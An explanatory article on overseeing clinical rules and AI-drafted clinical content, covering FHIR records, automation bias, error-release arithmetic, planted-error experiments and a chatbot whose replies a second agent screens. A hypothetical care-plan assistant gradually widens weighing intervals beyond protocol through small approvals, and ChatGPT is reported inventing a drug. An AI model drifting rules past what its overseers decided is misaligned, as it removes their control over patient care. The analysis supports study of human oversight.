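HL7's FHIR standard has a record type for shared rules, PlanDefinition, which can hold a protocol, an order set or the logic of an alert. Each record must have a status of draft, active, retired or unknown. It has separate fields for the date the publisher approved the content, which stays fixed, and the date of the last review. Other fields hold the version number, the period in which the rule applies, and the names of reviewers and endorsers.

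Only the status field is compulsory, so a hospital can publish an active order set with no approval date or reviewer, and the record will still be valid. Local policy has to make the other fields mandatory.

The dates can also be misleading. An alert may refer to a separate list of drug codes, and FHIR allows this with or without a version number for the list. Without one, software normally uses the latest list, so someone can change which patients the alert covers while its own version and approval date stay the same. Fixing the version prevents that but causes the amiodarone problem, where the alert keeps using the old list after new codes arrive. Either way, the rule's owner needs to be told whenever the list changes.

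### When an AI system proposes the change

Revising alerts is slow work. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 24 physicians and informatics specialists reviewed the hospital's alerts and eliminated 70,000 unnecessary firings a week, a 15% reduction. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could help by giving it the logic of seven alerts and asking what exclusions to add. Five experts then rated its 36 suggestions, mixed with 29 that human specialists had made earlier, without being told which were which. ChatGPT's suggestions were more than twice as long on average, so the experts may have guessed which ones it wrote.

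The AI suggestions scored 3.3 overall on a scale from 1 to 5, and the human ones scored 3.6. The gap was wider for usefulness (2.7 against 3.5) and for whether the expert would accept the suggestion without edits (1.8 against 2.8). Only two of the 36 AI suggestions scored at least 3 for acceptance without edits. But nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT, including some that named treatments missing from the existing rule. ChatGPT also recommended a nonexistent drug, "etanerfigut".

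One of ChatGPT's well-rated suggestions shows why a rule change needs more than an expert's approval of the wording. For an alert that warns doctors against ordering live vaccines for people with weak immune systems, ChatGPT proposed "Exclude: Patient is currently receiving radiation or chemotherapy treatment." The experts gave this 4.5 for usefulness, presumably because they took it to mean that such patients should not get the vaccine. An analyst who entered it literally, as an exclusion from the alert, would switch off the warning for some of the patients it is meant to protect. A human specialist had put the same idea as "Add an active chemotherapy criterion", which is much harder to implement the wrong way round. A test on past patients would reveal the mistake, because the alert would stop appearing for everyone on chemotherapy.

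AI can also help earlier in the process by finding out what is wrong with an alert. In *Why do users override alerts?*, another study at Vanderbilt, GPT-4 summarised clinicians' comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries more complete and more useful than those by two physicians (3.4 against 2.7), and GPT-4 wrote five of the eight best summaries.

Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are a poor guide to what an assistant would suggest today. Better models should invent fewer drugs, but a word like "exclude" will still be ambiguous because its meaning in ordinary English differs from its meaning in alert logic. The ratings also don't show how often experts would approve a faulty rule change or how that change would affect patients. Until someone measures both, an AI proposal should start at step one like any other, and the assistant's account should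 not have permission to edit live rules.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI as medical devices, and a manufacturer must normally apply again before significantly changing one. This process suits devices such as pacemakers better than software that is retrained every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

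For example, a company whose software estimates swallowing risk from video might get permission to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as accuracy on a fixed test set stays at or above a stated level. This is full change control, because the test and the pass mark are set before anyone sees the results.

A manufacturer's change plan covers only part of what can alter care. US law excludes much administrative software from its definition of a medical device, along with some decision support whose basis clinicians can review for themselves, so a tool that drafts notes may have no such plan. Where a plan exists, it governs the manufacturer's changes to its product, but not the hospital's own order sets and policy folder, or a local template that feeds the product's output into a care plan. An update can stay within the plan and still conflict with one of those. A hospital therefore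 needs notice of each update and should rerun its own past cases before relying on the new version.

### Drift through small approvals

Clinical practice can change while a rule stays the same. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic that interrupt staff as they work. One alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to dismiss it far more often. The technical reviewers found no error in its logic, and nobody had edited it. Around that time, however, Mayo had stopped requiring masks everywhere and kept the requirement only for high-risk patients. The masking policy was probably not the only cause, because most of the dismissals came from one site, which had many new nurses and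 where bedside nurses thought handling the alert was not their job. Mayo's panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert. The team concluded that an alert needs an owner for as long as it is in use, not just at its launch.

An AI assistant could also change a shared care rule slowly, through approvals for individual residents. Suppose a protocol requires staff to weigh residents at risk of malnutrition every 7 days. The assistant drafts each resident's care-plan entry, using recently approved entries as examples. A nurse approves an interval of 9 days for a stable resident who hates being weighed. The assistant then suggests 9 days for similar residents, later 11, and eventually 14. At each step, a reviewer sees an interval two or three days longer than the last, with a plausible reason. After a year, staff weigh most of these residents half as often as the protocol requires,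 though nobody decided to make that change.

The alert studies counted how often alerts fired and were dismissed, but none tracked whether small approvals added up to a new rule, so that possibility is an inference. Whether it happens, and how fast, would depend on how the assistant picks its examples and how often reviewers go back to the protocol.

US hospital rules already require regular review of standing orders, order sets and protocols. A committee that only rereads the text would miss this problem, because the text has not changed. It would have to compare every active entry with the written protocol, say once a quarter, and count how many residents have an interval longer than 7 days and how many of those entries give a reason. Comparing each quarter only with the one before would show a shift of only a day or two, which would raise no alarm. Control charts have the same weakness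 if the software keeps recalculating the "usual range" from recent months, so the baseline should date from the day the rule was approved. The committee should also check a sample of entries against the weights that staff recorded, because practice can also drift from the care plan.

If most entries differ from the protocol, the nurses may be right that weekly weighing is unnecessary. The owner should then propose weighing every 14 days as the new rule and test it on past residents' records, looking in particular for anyone whose weight loss a fortnightly check would have caught too late.

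## Why checking fails in theory

Every arrangement described so far works only if somebody notices what is wrong. Long before LLMs existed, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubted that people could do this reliably. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about operators in industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

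An AI assistant that summarises a 400-page health record may be no better than a doctor at judging what matters, but it can read the whole record, which doctors don't have time to do. A doctor would have to read all 400 pages to check the summary fully.

### Automation bias and complacency

Because of automation bias, people can miss an automated error even when they have seen the evidence against it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet. The order was for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure. The nurse noticed the mismatch but believed the screen. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

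Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. A nurse who approves "regular food" without opening the therapist's assessment is complacent. A second nurse who opens the assessment, sees level 5 and approves the draft anyway, assuming it must be based on a newer assessment, shows automation bias. Showing the assessment beside the draft would help the first nurse much more than the second.

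*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the two in one model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A nurse who clears her review queue during a medicines round is in that position. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are also less likely to catch errors at the end of a shift.

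Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias* that most research on clinical decision support shows that people perform better overall with it than without it. However, they are concerned that people often fail to recognise the new errors this support introduces.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. That limit may not apply directly to a nurse who reads and signs drafts, because she has something to do. Bainbridge also argued that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which does apply to the nurse.

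In the home with 80 drafts a day, the nurse would get about three faulty drafts a day if 4% were faulty. If 0.4% were, she would get one about every three days, and in between she would learn that she can skim without missing an error. PSQH cites research suggesting that people question automation less once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time, and both systems would easily meet that standard.

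Rare errors also make it harder to reward careful work. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 96% of the time when 4% of suggestions are wrong, and 99.6% of the time when 0.4% are wrong, so a manager who looks at overall accuracy can barely tell her from a careful colleague. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The same research supports using systems with predictable weak spots over systems that are equally reliable everywhere, because reviewers then know where to look.

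Two obvious remedies have drawbacks. Managers can make staff record what they checked, but Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staff could likewise tick a box marked "swallowing assessment checked" without taking in what the assessment says. Managers could also add artificial errors to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

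### Fluent text, omissions and anchoring

A tired carer's mistakes are often visible, such as a crossed-out word or a blank where the diet should be, but an LLM can write a guess in the same tidy sentences as a fact. If a fault cuts off three days of a week's notes, the LLM can still produce a smooth weekly summary from the other four. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls could compensate for a fault until it was too late to recover, and advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

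Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that writing a note and reviewing one are different mental tasks. The writer has to decide what matters and how the facts fit together, while a reviewer can accept fluent text with little effort. A note can therefore have every fact right and still give the wrong impression of what the clinician thought was important. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluency itself makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

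Giving reviewers more to read may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of AI agents that operate computers. People missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps at length. With a redesigned display they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. If a summary mentions a reassessment on Tuesday, the nurse can look for it in the source material, but if it leaves out the level 5 diet, she has to remember the diet or compare the whole summary with the source. Raka and colleagues cite research that found omission to be the most common error in AI-written notes. Reassuring wording adds to the problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias may be strongest when a machine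 advises that a case is normal, because clinicians then stop looking for other evidence. A summary that says "eating normally" could stop the nurse from looking further in the same way.

The order in which people read things also matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one meets. A nurse who reads "eating normally" and then the note "finished her lunch" will probably take the note as confirmation. If she had read the care plan first, she might have taken the same note as evidence that the minced diet was working. According to the AHRQ brief, people also struggle to think past the most obvious answer, and they examine an output less closely when it matches what they already suspect.

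A reviewer may also remember less about the case, which leaves less to check the draft against. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so the AHRQ brief suggests that clinicians who use scribes may recall fewer details about their patients. Bainbridge described a comparable problem among plant operators, who might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. A nurse who goes straight to her review queue after a week's leave has no such time to prepare.

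### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how much the catch rate matters:

errors released = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of drafts, e is the share that contain an error, and c is the catch rate, the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer corrects or rejects before they take effect. Suppose a group of clinics produces 2,000 drafts a week and 4% of them contain an error, which makes 80 erroneous drafts. Of these, 56 get through if the catch rate is 0.3, and 8 if it is 0.9.

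Reviewing all 2,000 drafts takes 16.7 hours a week at 30 seconds each and 66.7 hours at two minutes each, a difference of more than one full-time job.

A catch rate of 0.3 after 30 seconds is no reason to assume a rate of 0.9 after two minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an unreviewed paper, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. On that model, reviewers who catch 30% of the errors in the first 30 seconds catch 30% of the rest in the next 30, and so on. The errors remaining would fall from 80 to 56, 39, 27 and then 19, giving a catch rate of 0.76 after two minutes. To reach 0.9, reviewers would need about three and a quarter minutes per draft, or 108 hours a week. Even this estimate assumes that a reviewer could find every error by looking longer, which is false if the evidence is in a document she never opens.

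### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each draft adds another 16.7 hours of work a week. If she independently catches 30% of the errors, she finds about 17 of the 56 that the first reviewer missed, which takes roughly an hour per error and leaves about 39. If she catches only 10% of what the first reviewer missed, she finds about 6, which takes three hours per error and leaves about 50.

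The worse result is more likely when both reviewers rely on the same draft. Suppose 28 of the 80 errors are visible on the page, such as a dose ten times too high, and each reviewer catches 80% of those. The other 52 are omissions and outdated facts that a reviewer would normally need the care plan to find. Neither reviewer opens the plan, so each catches only 3% of these errors, by luck or memory. The first reviewer catches about 24 of the 80 errors, a catch rate of 0.3. Nearly all the errors she misses are of the second kind, so the second reviewer finds only about 6 more.

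In this example the reviewers work equally hard and never influence each other, but they miss mostly the same errors. In practice the overlap could be greater, because the same phrase may anchor both reviewers. If the second reviewer opened the care plan and caught half of the remaining hidden errors, about 26 errors would get through instead of 50.

### When a better model still helps

A better model makes fewer errors, but its reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error share goes from e₁ to e₂ and the catch rate from c₁ to c₂. With the same number of drafts, fewer errors get through if

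e₂ × (1 − c₂) < e₁ × (1 − c₁).

In the clinics with a catch rate of 0.9, 8 errors get through each week. A new model halves the error share to 2%, which leaves 40 errors a week for reviewers to catch. If the catch rate falls to 0.8, 8 errors still get through. If it falls to 0.7, 12 get through, which is worse than before even though the model makes half as many errors. Had the new model cut the error share to 1%, only 6 would get through at a catch rate of 0.7.

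A new model is certain to reduce the number of released errors, even if everyone stops checking, if e₂ is below e₁ × (1 − c₁). This requires an error share below 2.8% at clinics with a catch rate of 0.3, and below 0.4% at those with a catch rate of 0.9. If a better model makes reviewers less careful, released errors could therefore rise most at the clinics where reviewers had been catching the most.

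People may check less carefully when the AI is better. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert.

It can also be rational for a reviewer to check less as the AI improves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true share of drafts with errors weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error would take up later. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed one takes up ten hours later. The reviewer then lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, or 17 out of 2,000, whether the AI makes errors in 4% or 2% of them. Lowering the AI's error share from 4% to 2% cuts checking from about 7.8 minutes per draft to 4.3, but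 does not make the records more accurate. They improve only when the AI's error share falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time.

Misplaced trust does more harm. If the reviewer believed that 2% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 4%, she would check for 4.3 minutes and let through 34 errors instead of 17. Lijo tested a larger underestimate on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the AI let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate.

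Lijo measures the harm from a missed error in minutes, which suits an error in a business report better than one that makes a resident choke. The reviewer may not suffer that harm, and so may check less than the resident would want. The total number of errors can also mislead, because a new model might get far more dates right and still leave out diets as often as the old one. It therefore makes sense to apply the formula separately to the errors that could seriously hurt someone.

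### What the theory cannot supply

The formula needs an error share and a catch rate, but a clinic's ordinary records contain neither. They show only how many errors reviewers corrected, which is N × e × c. Twenty-four corrections a week could mean that reviewers caught 30% of 80 errors and missed 56, or that they caught 90% of about 27 errors and missed about 3.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can badly underestimate the number of errors. Suppose two reviewers separately read all 2,000 drafts in the example with 28 visible errors and 52 hidden ones. Each would be expected to find 24 errors, 18 of them the same. Because the second reviewer found three-quarters of the errors the first found, one might infer that each finds three-quarters of all errors, which would put the total at 32 instead of 80.

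To estimate the error share, someone with enough time and access to the full record has to audit a sample of drafts. Finding no errors means little unless the sample is large, as with test runs of a new template. Lijo calculates that an auditor would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error share is below 0.85%.

The theory also gives no figure for how quickly attention falls as a model improves, or how far two reviewers' blind spots overlap. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, notes that researchers had a good understanding of when complacency occurs but no strong psychological theory to explain it. Studies of scribes in use have not supplied the missing figures. Raka and colleagues point out that these studies measured time and workload, not whether clinicians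 caught errors. The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put known errors into drafts and count how many reviewers find.

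## Experiments that plant errors in AI output

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* that closely resembles a real review gate. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of these, and only one physician corrected all four.

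### Four bad replies out of eighteen

The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- a misspelled medicine name;
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
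- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

A physician had to know the current guidance to catch the vaccine error, but could catch the error in the ketoacidosis case with ordinary medical knowledge and a careful reading of the message. That makes the result more worrying than if a nurse had approved "eating normally" without having the care plan to check.

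Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, as epocrates reports. Only five corrected the reply about the child.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unedited. Another four to eight per draft made edits but left the error in. They may have shortened a paragraph or made the greeting warmer. A manager who treated edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful.

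In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one physician had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had sent a fictitious patient a draft that still contained an error. A hospital will therefore learn very little about whether its review gate works by asking staff whether they trust the drafting tool.

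Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This fits Bainbridge's argument about reliable systems, but the experiment could not test this explanation because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts. A test would need a second group whose drafts had a different share of errors. Biro and colleagues also suggest that it is hard to think past a plausible answer, which could have kept a physician who read about stomach viruses from considering diabetes.

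The experiment also had no comparison group that answered the messages without a draft. Some of these physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply, and some might have given outdated vaccine advice from memory. So the experiment measures how many errors got through review, but not how many more errors physicians made because of the AI.

The study was also small. If five out of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, and even 50% would be poor when the patient is a child with ketoacidosis.

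Researchers at Mass General Brigham had already argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 that AI drafts could reduce clinicians' work and help educate patients, provided a clinician reviewed each reply before it was sent, according to TechTarget. Medical Economics reports that more than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, so the quality of that review matters a great deal.

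### Wrong advice for physicians trained in AI

Training is an obvious remedy to try. All 44 physicians in a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026) had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

The physicians, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and could choose to read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial record, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically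 significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. On the top diagnosis alone, the groups averaged 90.5% and 76.1%.

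A physician who read a wrong recommendation may have lost more than 14 points. Half of the treatment group's cases came with sound advice, and some physicians did not consult ChatGPT at all. If the 14-point average covers all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases would be about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the AI training helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the result shows only that the training did not prevent the effect in these physicians.

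### Is it the AI, or just bad advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A misleading referral letter can also worsen a doctor's diagnosis, but this would not be called automation bias.

The trial's results can't settle this objection, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT. The trial needed a third group of physicians who received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but were told that a human colleague had written them. Trust in machines would not explain the result if that group also lost 14 points. If it lost only 5, the other 9 points would be due to the advice coming from an AI system.

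The trial's comparison group saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, which probably helped, so the 14-point difference may combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Adding a group with no advice would separate these effects. If physicians without any AI would have averaged 73%, for example, then the flawed recommendations did no net harm, and the whole difference came from the help that the comparison group received.

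There is some evidence on both points. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians saw the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which supports the objection.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than none, but the harm may not depend much on whether a person or an AI gave the advice.

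A hospital's choice of remedy should depend on whether physicians accept wrong AI advice because of automation bias or because they are too trusting of advice in general. A reminder that an AI wrote the draft might help physicians who trust machines too much. It would do little for those who anchor on any advice, and it would make more sense to show them the evidence before the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested behavioural cues in a separate trial.

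The objection also does not weaken the case for a review gate. A gate has to stop wrong information from any source, and an AI assistant can produce far more text in a day than a misinformed colleague can.

### Earlier evidence from mammograms

Before LLMs were common in clinics, Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists with planted errors. In their 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

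The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but very experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of those images.

A 2026 experiment addresses omissions more directly. Ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal because there were few readers and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

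Still, this experiment includes a comparison with unaided reviewers, which the patient-message simulation lacks. It suggests an omission in the AI's output can make a reviewer perform worse than she would have without AI.

### Lower failure rates in pathology and discharge notes

Two other studies reported much smaller numbers. They used a working model's own mistakes, so neither strictly planted errors, but both recorded what experts did when the AI was wrong.

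In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists first did this alone, then assessed the same images with an AI estimate after a two-week break. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

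In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%, a specialist who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI estimate. In 29 others, a specialist who had been wrong switched to a right answer that matched it. Switching to agree with the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on this decision, but the estimates as a whole improved. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when the specialists had AI support.

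Half of the assessments had a 10-second countdown. These harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 each, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The misled specialists were on average 27.8 points away from the true percentage with the countdown and 19.4 points away without it. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily change in a larger study.

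The AI may not have caused all 38 switches. A pathologist who estimates 26% one week could well estimate 24% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

The other study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), tested an LLM that drafts discharge notes for emergency patients. Six physicians in Seoul wrote notes for 50 cases by hand, took a one-hour break, and then edited AI drafts for the same 50 cases. Their median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

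An audit of the 50 drafts found one hallucination, an entry for a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

This result is far better than the patient-message simulation's. One reason is that the physicians had written up the same patient by hand shortly before, so they could compare the draft with a fresh memory. Whether the patient got a splint is also a concrete fact. In ordinary use, a physician has usually seen the patient, which helps in a similar way, but she hasn't written her own note first, because the tool is meant to do that for her.

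The experiment also planted only one error, an invented splint, so even a precise catch rate would be weak evidence of how often missed allergies are caught. Five out of six is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the same items and found them missing from 21 of the 36 notes. They concluded that the items were probably unimportant, which is a reasonable guess, though doctors also leave out important things. Song and colleagues did not report how often the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, so the study has no catch rate for omissions.

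In one of the study's less prominent results, the edited notes scored slightly lower than the untouched AI drafts. Three emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written. They gave the AI drafts 4.45 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, compared with 4.38 and 4.23 for the edited versions. The editors made the notes more concise and may have cut something useful. These differences are small, though, and probably mattered less than the single invented splint. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness, and when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first 50 cases, the differences in correctness and completeness were no longer significant.

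### Why 7% and two-thirds do not conflict

The figures for primary care physicians (two-thirds), pathologists (7%) and emergency physicians (17%) are not directly comparable as rates of missed errors because they have different denominators.

The two-thirds figure from the patient-message simulation is a share of the erroneous drafts, while the 7% from the pathology study is a share of all AI-supported assessments. Those include assessments where the AI was right and ones where the specialist had been wrong from the start, neither of which could count as the AI misleading the specialist under the researchers' definition.

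Calculating something like a catch rate from the pathology study would require dividing the 38 harmful switches by the number of assessments in which the specialist had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong. If there were 190 such assessments, the specialists followed the AI into error in 20% of them. If there were 76, they did so in half. The published 7% is compatible with either rate.

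The 20 physicians in the message simulation reviewed 360 drafts in total, 80 of which contained errors. They let through roughly 55 of the erroneous drafts, which is about 15% of all the drafts they reviewed.

| Study | Errors that got through | Share of the chances to catch an error | Share of everything reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | About 55 | About two-thirds of 80 | About 15% of 360 |
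| Pathology | 38 | Not known | About 7% of 560 |
| Discharge notes (invented procedure only) | 1 | 17% of 6 | 0.3% of 300 |

The studies look more alike in the right-hand column, but it is no better for ranking them. It depends heavily on how many errors there were to begin with, which the experimenters chose in the message simulation. If Biro and colleagues had added 82 correct drafts to their 18 and the physicians had behaved the same way, the 15% would have fallen below 3%.

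Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in a review of earlier decision-support systems. Those older figures also refer to right answers that turned wrong after bad advice. It would be dangerous for a hospital to conclude from them that its staff catch around nine in ten errors.

Even with the same denominator, the tasks would differ. The pathologists had already made their own estimates and could compare the AI's with them, whereas the primary care physicians saw a finished reply before writing anything. Rosbach and colleagues calculated that the pathologists gave their own earlier estimates slightly more weight than the AI's, which a reviewer who never forms her own view cannot do.

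### From the experiment to the clinic

Planting errors is a very good way to show which failures are possible. In one group of 20 qualified physicians, most approved a reply that dismissed a child's ketoacidosis. Hospitals should therefore not rely on a doctor's check alone to protect against serious errors, however senior the doctor.

The experiments can't give a hospital a catch rate to put into the formula for released errors, partly because they contain far too many errors. The AI output was wrong in 22% of the drafts in the message simulation, 30% of the main set of mammograms, and 50% of the cases in the treatment group of the ChatGPT trial.

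Researchers have little choice but to plant errors. If 1% of drafts were wrong, each physician would have to review about 400 of them to see four errors. At two minutes a draft, that would take more than 13 hours, and few physicians would volunteer for it.

Catch rates in ordinary work could be lower than in these experiments if attention falls when errors are rare, as the theory predicts. Volunteers who know researchers will examine their answers may also take more care than they would at the end of a clinic.

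Other differences may make physicians more likely to catch errors in practice than in the simulation. A wrong reply about a fictitious child harms no one. With a real child, the physician may remember the family, look up the last blood test or phone the mother. She can also ignore the draft and write her own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots of AI replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. In the simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited, though an edited draft can still contain the error. Nobody knows which set of differences has the stronger effect.

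The catch rate in an experiment also depends on which errors are planted. An experimenter who planted tenfold overdoses would probably report a high rate, and one who planted missing allergies a low one. Either rate could be accurate for the planted errors but differ from the hospital's real catch rate, which is an average over all the mistakes its assistant makes, weighted by how common each one is.

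Newer models make the Qazi trial's result harder to interpret. The trial used ChatGPT-4o, which was already an old model when the trial appeared. The result is still valid, since the researchers wrote the errors themselves and a physician's reaction to a wrong sentence doesn't necessarily depend on which model wrote the rest of the page. But today's models probably misspell fewer medicine names, so the remaining errors may take more knowledge to find.

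The participants in these studies were also nearly all doctors, each judging one patient, image or message at a time. The nurse who approves a diet entry has less medical training but may have had years of daily contact with the resident. A committee that approves a new summary template has no single patient to consider. An experiment for that committee would plant a fault in the template, such as a diet line that defaults to "regular", and count how many members notice it before the template goes live.

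## Experiments that change how review is done

Most of the planted-error experiments tested a single way of reviewing, so they show how often people miss mistakes but not what would help them miss fewer. Other researchers have changed part of the review, such as what the screen shows or when the AI's answer appears, and measured whether people then made better decisions.

### A chatbot that may not give advice

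In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a review gate for g-AMIE, a chatbot that takes patients' histories. g-AMIE is a restricted version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. Only a physician can release a diagnosis or treatment plan.

The chatbot interviews the patient by text in three phases. It first asks broadly about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. It then gives the patient a summary, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

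A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation for their care, such as a drug, a test or a referral. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. The first agent's prompt already forbids advice, but patients may press for an answer, and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. The second agent also follows a prompt, so it makes advice less likely to reach the patient but can't rule it out.

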